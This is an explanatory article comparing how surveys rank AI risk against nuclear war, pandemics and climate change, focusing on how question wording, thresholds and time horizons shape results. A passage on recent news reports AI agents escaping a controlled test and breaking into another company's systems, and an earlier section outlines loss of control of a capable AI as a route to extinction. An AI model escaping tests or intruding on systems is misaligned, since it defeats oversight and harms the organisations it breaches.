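# How AI ranks against war, pandemics and environmental collapse, and why the ranking depends on the question

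## What does it mean to say that one large-scale risk outranks another?

Large-scale risks are dangers that could do serious harm across much of the world, such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and, in more recent lists, artificial intelligence (AI). Governments compare these risks to plan for them, charities to decide what to fund, and pollsters to find out what people fear. The US research institute RAND (2024) assessed six of them for the Department of Homeland Security: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. Such comparisons often rank the risks, and AI's place varies considerably from one comparison to the next.

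Two American polls show how much the answers can differ. In September 2026, about two-thirds of US adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But in the August 2025 poll behind YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), more than half of respondents picked nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of human extinction, and only about one in six picked AI.

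Some people may have changed their minds in the year between the polls, but the answers are compatible even if nobody did. YouGov, a polling company, let people choose up to three causes, so someone who saw a moderate risk from AI and larger ones from nuclear weapons, a pandemic and climate change would have had no choice left for AI. Whether AI ranks high depends on what the ranking measures, what period it covers, and which other dangers it includes.

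### Likelihood, severity, worry and priority

Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen within some period, and severity is the harm it would do if it happened. Both are properties of the event, so an estimate of either can be right or wrong, although nobody may be able to check estimates for unprecedented events. Worry is a state of the person answering. It depends on how likely and severe they think the event is, and also on dread, familiarity and recent news. Priority is about which problem should get the next unit of money, time or political attention.

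People can rate two risks as about equally likely but expect one to have a greater impact. In an earlier survey of Americans, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had respondents score 15 global risks separately for likelihood and impact, and *Appendix C* to their report gives the averages. Respondents put the chance of a failure to address climate change at 56% and of a failure of regional or global governance at 55%, but they gave the governance failure a higher impact score, 2.46 against 2.25.

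People can worry more about one risk even when they think another is more likely. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, compared with 44% for AI. But 46% were concerned about AI and 42% about an act of God. AI's four-point lead is small given the poll's margin of error of about three points, but the disappearance of the act of God's 18-point lead is too large to put down to chance. Perhaps some people who expect God to end the world do not dread it.

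The gap between likelihood and priority is wider still. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, of whom 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters polled, left AI out of their top two. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. That seems plausible, but the poll doesn't show that these voters "don't care", as the headline says. A voter can care a great deal about AI and still name rent and health care first, especially if elections seem a poor tool for dealing with AI.

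These figures are evidence of what voters believe and what they want politicians to attend to, not of how large the risk is or whether it deserves more effort. Even a large risk may not deserve it. The impact of an asteroid ten kilometres wide, like the one that probably killed off the dinosaurs, would be about as severe as any event on these lists. But astronomers have already traced the paths of 95% of the asteroids wider than one kilometre, so much of the cheapest protective work is done.

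### Catastrophe, extinction and the period in question

Comparing risks by severity requires a threshold, and researchers use two main ones. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being across the world. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Such a loss could be a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a lasting dystopia in which people survive but can no longer shape their future.

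Researchers have not agreed on how much harm makes a catastrophe global. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) describes two proposed thresholds in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research on what could kill everyone. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses the death of a tenth of the world's population, more than 800 million people today. The 1918 influenza killed between 17.4 million and 100 million people, at most about 5% of those then alive, so it meets the first threshold but falls well short of the second. Zhang and Dafoe also used a tenth of the world's population, but *Appendix B* to their report refers to people who suffer a "significant negative impact", a much lower bar than death.

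A threat can rank above others as a global catastrophic risk and below them as an existential risk, and nuclear war is the clearest case. In a large exchange, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one estimate that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. He also cites a rival model with less soot and milder effects. He thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. Moon, LaTourrette and colleagues likewise judge in their RAND assessment that nuclear war is unlikely to pose a risk of human extinction.

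The reverse may be true of AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three routes from AI to global catastrophe: people could use AI to wage more destructive wars, AI could speed up dangerous science beyond what governments can manage, or people could lose control of a system more capable than themselves that pursues its goals with indifference to human survival. The third route leads most directly to extinction. Many research leaders think it highly unlikely, and there is no past event from which to estimate its probability. Still, someone who gives it even a modest chance can consistently hold that nuclear war is the greater catastrophic risk and AI the greater existential one.

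This makes the result of YouGov's August 2025 poll rather odd. YouGov asked specifically about extinction, and nuclear war still came first. Either the public disagrees with the researchers about what a nuclear war would do, or many respondents took "extinction" loosely to mean destruction on a terrible scale. We can't tell which from the published results.

The threshold of harm matters just as much within a single threat. In a YouGov survey, a quarter of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that climate change would cause human extinction. But 56% thought it likely that the world would lose some cities to rising seas, and 58% expected serious damage to the global economy.

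The ranking of risks also depends on the time horizon, the period over which people judge them. In YouGov's poll of April 2023, 18% of respondents thought the end of the human race at least somewhat likely within ten years, and 51% thought so for the next thousand. A longer period includes the shorter one, so it can't lower a probability, but it can raise some probabilities more than others and so change the order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one threat has a 0.5% chance of striking each year, while another has no chance of striking for ten years and a 1% chance each year after that. Over a decade, the first threat is more likely to strike, by 4.9% to zero. Over a century, the second is more likely, by about 60% to 39%. Two forecasters could agree on all these yearly chances and still rank the threats differently because they chose different periods.

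Pollsters do not always specify a time period. When YouGov asked Americans about nuclear war involving the United States in the next ten years, 46% thought it likely. Its August 2025 question on the causes of extinction gave no time period, so respondents could have been thinking of next year or the distant future.

### The forms of the question

Pollsters have several ways of asking about threats, and each yields a different kind of result.

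In a single-issue question, the pollster asks about one threat. Earlier in April 2023, for instance, YouGov had asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about the possibility of AI causing the end of the human race. Such answers show how concerned people are about AI, but not how they rank it against other threats.

A list question asks people to rate, pick or rank several threats. People who rate each threat can give them all the same score. In YouGov's poll on nine causes, one respondent in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine, and 17% were at least somewhat concerned about none. With rating questions, the pollster ranks the threats afterwards by comparing the share of people who gave each one a high rating.

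Some surveys ask people to pick one threat or a fixed number of them. The survey behind the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans More Concerned about Threats at Home Than Abroad*, for example, asked which of five dangers was the most concerning threat to humanity. This method separates the top threats sharply, but when people can pick only one, their second-greatest fear counts no more than a danger they have never thought about.

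In a ranking question, people put all the items in order, so the pollster learns which threats came second and third as well as first, but not how far apart they are. Respondents must also rank dangers they know little about.

In free recall, people name threats in their own words, without a list. This method measures salience, or how readily a threat comes to mind unprompted. A low figure for AI may mean that people dismiss the danger, or only that they did not think of it in the few seconds they gave the question. Free recall can also supply items for the lists that other methods use. YouGov, for example, compiled its nine causes partly from answers to an earlier open-ended question.

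### What the labels cover

People have to decide what a threat's name refers to before they can rank it, and "AI risk" can refer to almost anything that might go wrong with the technology. It may mean job losses, or a hiring or lending system that treats some groups unfairly. It may also mean misuse, where someone uses AI to commit fraud, break into computers or build a weapon, or loss of control, where a system causes harm that nobody intended and can't be stopped. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate AI risk, adds harm to relationships and mental health, and proposes that campaigners mobilise the public around everyday concerns like these.

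How much people worry about AI depends on which risk they have in mind. Commenting on the results in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 62% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but that belief was not relevant to the question about extinction. That question listed "Robots / artificial intelligence" alongside a zombie apocalypse and an alien invasion, which may have made some respondents think of films.

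"Environmental collapse" is also a loose category. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review covers global warming, species loss, pollution, soil erosion, deforestation, resource depletion, and chemicals that may reduce fertility. A survey can combine these or list them separately. YouGov listed "global warming / climate change" and "the bees dying out" as separate causes of extinction, and 34% of respondents chose the climate while 11% chose the bees. If everyone who chose either would have chosen a combined option, it would have drawn between 34% and 45%, depending on how many people chose both. The wording can also change which event people are judging. Zhang and Dafoe asked about a failure to address climate change, which a person could think very likely without expecting a collapse.

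Splitting one threat into several items can change the order as well as the shares. YouGov's April 2023 list of nine causes included both nuclear weapons and world war, and 66% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about each. AI came fifth. If YouGov had listed war as a single item, AI would probably have come fourth, with no change in how anyone felt about AI.

Overlap between the labels is harder to fix with better wording. Moon and colleagues treat nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage as harms that AI could make worse, alongside the disruption of government and the economy and a loss of human power over the future. Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a pathogen that kills millions of people. An analyst could count those deaths under pandemics, AI or terrorism, and the choice would move AI up or down the ranking even though the expected number of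 deaths stayed the same.

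## Where does AI stand when people choose among many threats?

AI ranks in the middle or near the bottom in most surveys that compare it with other large dangers. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found it near the bottom in 2018, before ChatGPT's release, and YouGov found it in the middle in 2025, far behind nuclear war. The main exception is a 2026 survey in which people in 15 countries put AI ahead of immigration and energy security among their concerns. But pollsters worded these questions differently and offered different lists of threats, so a higher rank in a later survey doesn't always mean people have grown more worried.

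### Fifteen risks, one at a time

Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 US adults to judge five risks each, picked at random from a list of 15 and shown one at a time, so nobody compared AI directly with all the others. According to the questionnaire published by the research centre GovAI, people first used a slider to say how likely each risk was to happen "globally within the next 10 years". They then rated how badly it would affect several countries or industries, from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic).

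Natural disasters (69%) and large-scale cyber attacks (68%) had the highest average likelihood in GovAI's results. AI and synthetic biology, which includes genetic engineering, tied for the lowest, at 45%. AI also had the second-lowest average impact, at 2.29, just above the failure to address climate change, while weapons of mass destruction had the highest, at 3.04. Multiplying each risk's two averages gives a crude measure of expected loss, the probability of an event times the harm it would do. AI ranks last on that measure, with 1.03 compared with 1.98 for natural disasters.

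But people disagreed widely about AI. About 15% expected its impact to be catastrophic, the same share as for a conflict between major countries, but 22% expected its impact to be minimal or minor, compared with only 6% for a conflict. Answers on likelihood were similarly split. Slightly more people thought harm from AI very likely than harm from weapons of mass destruction (8% against 6%), but more also gave it less than a 20% chance (28% against 21%). So AI's averages were low because many people dismissed the danger, even though about as many expected a catastrophe from AI as from war. Another 15% said they did not know how large AI's impact would be, and the average leaves them out.

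The wording of the item may also have lowered AI's score. Zhang and Dafoe asked about "harmful consequences" of AI, intended or unintended, that cause widespread harm to people, the economy and the environment. That describes no particular event, whereas most people can picture a flood or a terrorist attack. In the same survey, they also asked how likely each of 13 specific AI problems, such as surveillance, digital manipulation and hiring bias, was to affect large numbers of people. The average estimates for effects on people around the world ranged from 58% for the failure of a critical AI system to 71% for surveillance, all above the 45% for harmful consequences in general.

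The two sets of figures do not strictly contradict each other, because Zhang and Dafoe defined a global risk as one that affects at least a tenth of humanity, and a problem can affect many people without reaching that level. Still, if the list of 15 had named surveillance by AI instead of AI in general, AI might well have ranked near the top.

A low public ranking is also weak evidence that a risk is small. The uncontrolled spread of infectious disease ranked twelfth of the 15 for likelihood, with an average of 50%, and the Covid-19 pandemic began within two years.

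### One choice or three

Zhang and Dafoe's method let people rate AI and nuclear weapons equally high. In September 2023 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, instead had the polling company Ipsos ask 3,242 US adults to choose which of five threats to humanity concerned them most. Nuclear war came first with 37%, followed by climate change (30%), a pandemic (16%) and AI (14%), which leaves about 3% for an asteroid.

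Lama El Baz and Jinwan Park, who wrote up the results for the Council, concluded that Americans were far less concerned about AI. The question can't establish this, because the 86% who did not choose AI include anyone who considered it a close second.

Answers differed widely by party. Half of Democrats chose climate change and 7% chose AI. Among Republicans, 9% chose climate change and 22% chose AI, which ranked second because a pandemic and an asteroid together drew 19%. Independents fell in between, with 29% choosing climate change and 15% choosing AI.

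Republicans were also more likely to choose nuclear war. Half of them did, compared with 27% of Democrats. Most of that gap probably arises because people could pick only one threat and fewer Republicans picked climate change. Among people who did not choose climate change, 55% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats chose nuclear war, while 24% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats chose AI. So Republicans probably were more inclined than Democrats to name AI, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

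Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also had Americans choose one threat, but it asked for the most likely cause of human extinction rather than the most concerning threat. It estimated that 42% would choose nuclear war and only 4% AI, the lowest share of the five threats it named. Nuclear war did about as well as in the Council's survey, but AI did much worse. One possible reason is that more people find AI troubling than think it the most likely cause of extinction, though the two lists of threats may also have differed in other ways.

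Giving people more choices did not move AI much higher. In August 2025, YouGov showed 1,128 US adult citizens a list of 11 possible causes and asked them to select up to three that were "the most likely to cause human extinction". Nuclear war led with 55%, ahead of climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and a meteor or asteroid (22%). AI was fifth with 16%, one point ahead of a volcano or tsunami.

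The limit of three choices kept some people from choosing AI, but it can't explain the whole result. The shares for all the causes, including "other", add up to about 208%, or roughly two choices per person. So at least three in ten respondents chose fewer than three causes, and most of them evidently did not choose AI.

When respondents could choose three threats, 56% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans selected nuclear war, so the party gap disappeared. This supports the view that the gap in the Council's survey arose mostly because respondents could choose only one threat. Among Republicans, 18% selected AI, compared with 12% of Democrats, a difference small enough to be chance in samples of this size. The age gap was larger, with 21% of adults under 30 selecting AI, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over.

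YouGov asked 1,101 US adult citizens the same question six weeks later and reported the results in *The Rapture* (2025). Nuclear war led again with 51%. AI fell four points to 12% and dropped to seventh place, behind a religious apocalypse at 14%. That fall is about as large as chance alone could produce between two polls of this size.

Some people had predicted that the Rapture, in which Christians would rise to heaven, would take place on 23 September 2025, two days before the poll began. In the published order, the question on extinction also follows ten others about God, the Bible and the end of the world. That might have led people to think about religion rather than technology, although the share choosing a religious apocalypse rose by only two points.

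### Threats that people name unprompted

All these surveys reminded people that AI was a possible threat. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risk from AI, avoided this by asking people to "list three events, in order of probability" that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It counted people as aware of the risk if they named AI, robots or computers, but not if they wrote only "technology".

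The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest round. The group recruited 300 adults living in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

With samples that small, the margin of error is about plus or minus five points for the 24% figure and three points for the 7% figure. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be due to chance, but the overall rise from 7% to 24% is too large for that, and the latest rise of nine points probably is too.

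The figures are subject to bias as well as sampling error, because people who sign up for Prolific differ from the public as a whole. A constant bias would distort each round's figure but not the trend. The bias may have changed, though, if people who use such sites have increasingly come across AI in their work there.

The author who reported the series on the web forum LessWrong noted that some participants did not take every question seriously and that some gave plainly contradictory answers. The author called the method rough and did not think the 24% very meaningful by itself, but was confident that awareness was rising.

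Readers of the post raised two objections. Someone may be well aware of the danger from AI but leave it out because three other threats seem more probable. And of two people who both name AI, one may think extinction quite likely while the other thinks it almost impossible but has to write something.

The author doubted that either point mattered much, because few people have three other serious fears about extinction. YouGov's results count against this reply, since more than a fifth of Americans selected each of four causes other than AI from a list. The second objection is even stronger, because respondents must name three events whether or not they think extinction is at all likely. The series is best read as a measure of salience.

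It is a little surprising that 24% named AI from memory when only 16% and then 12% picked it from YouGov's list, since a list ought to help people who would not have thought of AI themselves. But a list also reminds them of other threats, and YouGov polled a broader sample of the population than Prolific provides. The Observatory also specified a period of 100 years, while YouGov specified none.

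### AI among everyday worries

AI can rank higher when the list includes ordinary worries as well as catastrophes, especially if the AI item is about jobs. Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025) gives the share of Americans who were afraid or very afraid of each item on a long list. AI replacing people in the workplace frightened 49.2%, compared with 52.3% for biological warfare, 44.6% for being unemployed and 41.5% for climate change affecting the place where they live. Some people therefore seem to fear what AI will do to other people's jobs more than they fear losing their own.

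Corrupt government officials frightened far more people, 69.1%. But an AI item ranked above a climate item, which did not happen in the Council's or YouGov's lists. The climate item asked only about local effects, so it too was narrower than its counterparts in those surveys.

The widest survey to compare AI with other general concerns is by Public First, a London consultancy, which polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson reported the results in *AI becomes a top global concern*, published by the news outlet GZERO Media in June 2026. Just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration, energy security or geopolitical rivalries.

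Zhang and Johnson also mention inflation, war and climate change as global worries but give no figures for them, so AI ranked above "geopolitical rivalries", but it is unclear whether it ranked above war. They also do not give the exact question or the number of concerns each person could choose. A share of one third means much more if people could choose only two concerns than if they could choose five.

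"AI development" also covers more than extinction by AI. Public First's respondents worried about losing jobs, misuse by criminals and others, and humans losing control of advanced systems. Many described a future in which AI takes control. People who feared only for their jobs would have counted towards the same third as those who feared human extinction.

The published differences between countries concern optimism about AI rather than its place among other threats. People in the United States and Canada were the most negative overall about whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by those in France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most positive, ahead of people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Zhang and Johnson link the pessimism in richer countries to fears for white-collar and entry-level jobs, and the optimism elsewhere to hopes of economic growth.

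Nigerians may rank AI high among their concerns, since a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still count it among the most important issues of the next five years. The result also doesn't describe the whole world, because China was not among the 15 countries. With an average sample of about 1,200 per country, India would count about as much as Singapore unless Public First weighted the results by population.

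RAND used a much narrower list for its survey of the American public. *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* covers the same six dangers, from AI to supervolcanoes, that RAND's researchers assessed in 2024, so the public's views can be compared with the researchers'. But RAND's respondents could judge AI only against other catastrophes, while Public First's could weigh it against the cost of living. AI's rank on one list is therefore weak evidence of its rank on the other.

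### What has changed since 2018

AI's apparent rise over time coincides with changes in the survey question. AI tied for last of 15 threats on likelihood in 2018, ranked fourth of five in 2023, and ranked ahead of immigration in 2026. Its 2018 and 2023 rankings hardly differ when the comparison is limited to threats that appear in every list. The table below makes this comparison for four American surveys.

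| Survey and measure | Nuclear war or weapons | Climate change | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2018: likelihood within ten years | 49% | 56% | 50% | 45% |
| GovAI, 2018: impact, from 0 to 4 | 3.04 | 2.25 | 2.69 | 2.29 |
| Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 2023: most concerning of five threats | 37% | 30% | 16% | 14% |
| YouGov, August 2025: up to three causes of extinction | 55% | 34% | 26% | 16% |
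| YouGov, September 2025: same question | 51% | 35% | 26% | 12% |

AI comes last of the four in every row except the one for impact, where it ranks narrowly above climate change. The items match only loosely. Zhang and Dafoe's item on weapons, for example, included chemical and biological ones. Even so, order is safer to compare than percentages. Nobody can tell whether the difference between the Council's 14% and YouGov's 16% reflects a change of opinion, because YouGov's respondents had up to three choices, which tends to raise each share, and a longer list, which tends to lower it.

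A question repeated in the same words gives a better test. Rethink Priorities (2024) reported that about 17% of YouGov's respondents in 2023 selected AI as one of up to three likely causes of extinction, while 55% selected nuclear war and 38% climate change. Its summary does not name the country, but if the respondents were American, AI's share hardly changed between 2023 and August 2025, despite the attention AI received in those years.

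The rise in free recall does not require a change in the choices people make from a list. A list brings AI to everyone's attention, including people who would never have thought of it, so those choices can stay the same even if more people now think of AI without help. Timing may matter too. The Observatory's figure rose by only three points between April 2023 and April 2024, which is within the range of chance, so the clear gap between the two series depends on the Observatory's latest round. That round may be more recent than YouGov's 2025 polls.

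Public First has also tracked how people feel about AI in general. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, the balance of positive over negative feeling in the United States has fallen from strongly positive to barely positive in two years. Among Britons aged 18 to 24, it fell from 62% in 2023 to 46% in 2026. These are large changes, and comparing the same group over time is sound as long as Public First kept its wording. But AI's place among the threats would not change if fear of nuclear war or climate change grew just as fast.

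## What do people say when they are asked about AI alone?

Polls that ask only about AI get much higher percentages than polls that put it on a list. In September 2026, three American polls found that most people worried about AI harming humans or threatening their survival, but a year earlier only 12% to 16% had picked AI from YouGov's list of extinction causes. There was alarming news about AI in between, so part of the difference may be a real change of opinion. But Rethink Priorities asked the same people both kinds of question in April 2023, and its results show that a wide gap can appear without anyone changing their mind.

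### Three polls in September 2026

Politico commissioned one of the three polls from Public First, the consultancy that also ran the 15-country survey. Public First polled 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September and asked about the risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. According to The Express Tribune, 17% thought this "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The margin of error was 2.2 points.

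Those three answers add up to the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. But Public First asked how large the risk was, not whether people feared it. A "moderate" risk has no fixed size, and one person may use the word for a 5% chance of human extinction while another may use it only for a one-in-three chance. Without the moderate answers, the figure is 37%.

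The 17% is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it means about one American in six is nearly sure AI will end humanity. If so, many of them would probably treat AI as an urgent political issue, yet only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll had put it among their top two issues that summer. Perhaps some people chose the strongest answer to show how much they distrust the technology.

Donald Trump voters and Kamala Harris voters from the 2024 election largely agreed. In Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% of each group chose "almost certain", though Harris voters were more likely to see a significant risk (26% to 17%).

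On the same days, Public First also polled more than 2,000 people each in Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain. Across the six countries, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, and between 22% and 33% thought the risk very low or saw none, according to irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The Romanian broadcaster Digi24 put the share who saw at least a moderate risk at nearly two-thirds in France, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States.

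Americans were more likely to answer "almost certain", at 17% compared with a six-country average of 12%, which implies an average of about 11% in the other five countries.

In each of the six countries, between 45% (Germany) and 51% (the United Kingdom) of people thought AI was already good enough and wanted a pause in development to reduce the risks. Between 31% and 40% wanted development to continue. People in all six countries also tended to think that AI workers who warn of human extinction believe what they say. In the United States, about half thought so, while 26% considered the warnings marketing.

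Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the US-based Abundance Institute, told Politico that the results fit the classic pattern of a technology panic, with little harm today and much fear of the future. He noted that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. But inexperience can't explain all of the concern. If about a third of Americans rarely or never use AI and 63% see at least a moderate risk, then at least about 30% use it more often and still see such a risk. People also learn little about whether a future system could escape human control by drafting emails with a chatbot.

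All six countries in Public First's poll are rich and Western, which is a stronger reason for caution. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The two polls are compatible, but Public First's figures don't show that two-thirds of Indians or Nigerians would give the same answers as Americans.

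CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 US adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would misuse them, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Harming people is much less severe than destroying humanity, and a system that shut down a hospital's computers would count. The poll is therefore evidence of a broad fear of AI acting by itself, but it doesn't support any particular figure for extinction.

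Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 US adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to an agency report in Al-Ahed News, *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. In the results published by Quinnipiac University Poll, 38% were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

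The 73% total is the highest of the month, and the wording helps to explain why. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still be somewhat concerned that a future system "could potentially" threaten survival, because the stakes are so high. Public First instead asked respondents to judge the size of the risk.

The 73% includes people who fear misuse of AI as well as people who fear an AI takeover. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents (systems that act by themselves) doing so.

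Support for stopping AI development also depends on the alternatives offered. When Public First offered a choice between pausing and continuing, 48% of Americans wanted a pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it.

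### What was in the news

The pollsters were working during an unusually alarming period for AI. In July, agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Early in September, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, then put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

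On 12 September, the day before Public First began polling, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. On the last day of polling, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined a forum in Washington about the dangers of AI.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September, 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People who have just heard an AI executive warn of disaster may give pollsters more worried answers than they would at other times. The same news could have influenced all three polls, so their agreement is not evidence that the worry will last.

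The news can't have created the whole majority, however. In October 2025, nine months before the break-in at Hugging Face, YouGov polled 1,770 US adults for Yahoo. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

General attitudes to AI also moved little over the summer. In March 2026, 55% of the 1,397 adults Quinnipiac polled expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (Birnbaum 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). That was 11 points higher than in April 2025, but in late September the figure was 53%. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% to 39% between August and September, which could be chance in samples of this size.

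These comparisons suggest that the September news had a modest effect on how people feel about AI in general. They don't measure its effect on beliefs about extinction, which might change much more when researchers resign over that danger.

A belief about AI can stay widespread for a year without being settled. In the Yahoo poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. At least 24% of respondents must have given both answers. People might lose control of a system that isn't smarter than they are, but it seems more likely that many respondents judged each statement separately and agreed because it sounded plausible.

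Party politics could also change these answers. President Trump has called the warnings about AI a hoax. In Public First's poll, 43% of Harris voters and 34% of Trump voters saw a significant risk or thought destruction almost certain. An October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos found a wider gap, as 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The polls asked different questions and compared different groups, so they don't prove that the parties moved apart within a few weeks, but it wouldn't be surprising if they had.

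### Which answers count

The headline figure also depends on which answers the pollster adds together, as the table shows. The results come from questions about AI alone in American polls from 2025 and 2026.

| Poll | What people judged | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
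| Public First, September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |
| YouGov for Yahoo, October 2025 | Chance that AI will destroy humanity | Somewhat or very likely | 53% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very concerned | 38% |
| Public First, September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Significant or almost certain | 37% |
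| ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, October 2026 | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | High | 33% |
| The Argument, May and June 2026, registered voters | Chance that humanity will go extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |

All the figures over 50% include people who chose a middle answer, such as "moderate" or "somewhat". When only the stronger answers count, the share falls to between a third and two-fifths.

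The Argument's figure is an exception, since "likely" is similar to the answers YouGov counted, yet the share is only half as large. The wording may explain the gap, because someone could think that AI will "destroy humanity" by ruining work, truth and human relationships without expecting everybody to die, whereas "extinct" is hard to read that way. The timing doesn't explain it, because The Argument polled seven months later, when attitudes to AI had if anything become more negative.

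The ABC poll also compared extinction with other harms from AI. The most common worry was a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), followed by the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%) and rising inequality (54%). Extinction came last at 33%. So even when the comparison left out war and climate change, extinction worried fewer people than the more familiar dangers of AI.

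### One group of people and both kinds of question

None of this explains why AI ranks so low on lists. Single-issue polls and list polls are usually given to different people in different months, so the gap could come from the sample or the news. A poll that Rethink Priorities ran in April 2023 rules out both explanations. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) describes how 2,444 US adults answered several questions about AI alone and then chose the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list.

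Like the Existential Risk Observatory, they recruited people through Prolific, but they used a statistical model to correct for the unrepresentative sample. The model estimates how answers vary with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, then predicts how a population with the same mix as the United States would answer. This can't correct for differences between people who join survey websites and otherwise similar people who don't. Such differences matter less when comparing two answers from the same respondents.

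Elsey and Moss asked about likelihood and worry separately because they thought YouGov's earlier question about concern had mixed the two. A respondent could take "concerned" to mean how probable the event was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt about it.

Nine percent of respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. The most common answer for both periods was "not at all likely". In their daily lives, 72% worried little or not at all about the negative effects of AI, 21% worried a fair amount and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Yet 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, while 25% opposed it, and 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

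The same people then chose the most likely cause of extinction, and this gave the 42% for nuclear war and the 4% for AI. In a comment on the version that Rethink Priorities (2023) published on an online forum, a reader listed the other shares as 27% for climate change, 9% for an asteroid and 8% for a pandemic.

These results are consistent, because people can take the danger of AI seriously and want companies to be careful with it without thinking it is the greatest danger. If 22% of adults thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years and only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause, then at least 18% thought it that likely but did not choose it. That is more than four-fifths of the 22%. Likewise, at least nine in ten supporters of a pause put some other threat first or chose none.

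The 4% leaves out anyone who would have ranked AI second, as one of the researchers noted in the same comments. But 72% hardly worry about AI, and most people call extinction by AI slightly likely at most, so it seems doubtful that a very large share would have ranked it second.

Elsey and Moss tested whether people were embarrassed to admit that they expected extinction. They asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, on the theory that people will attribute to others a view they hesitate to admit themselves. The average guess was 18%, still a small minority, and the median was 13%, compared with the 9% who said they held the view. Some respondents may have hidden their beliefs, but they may also have overestimated how worried other people were.

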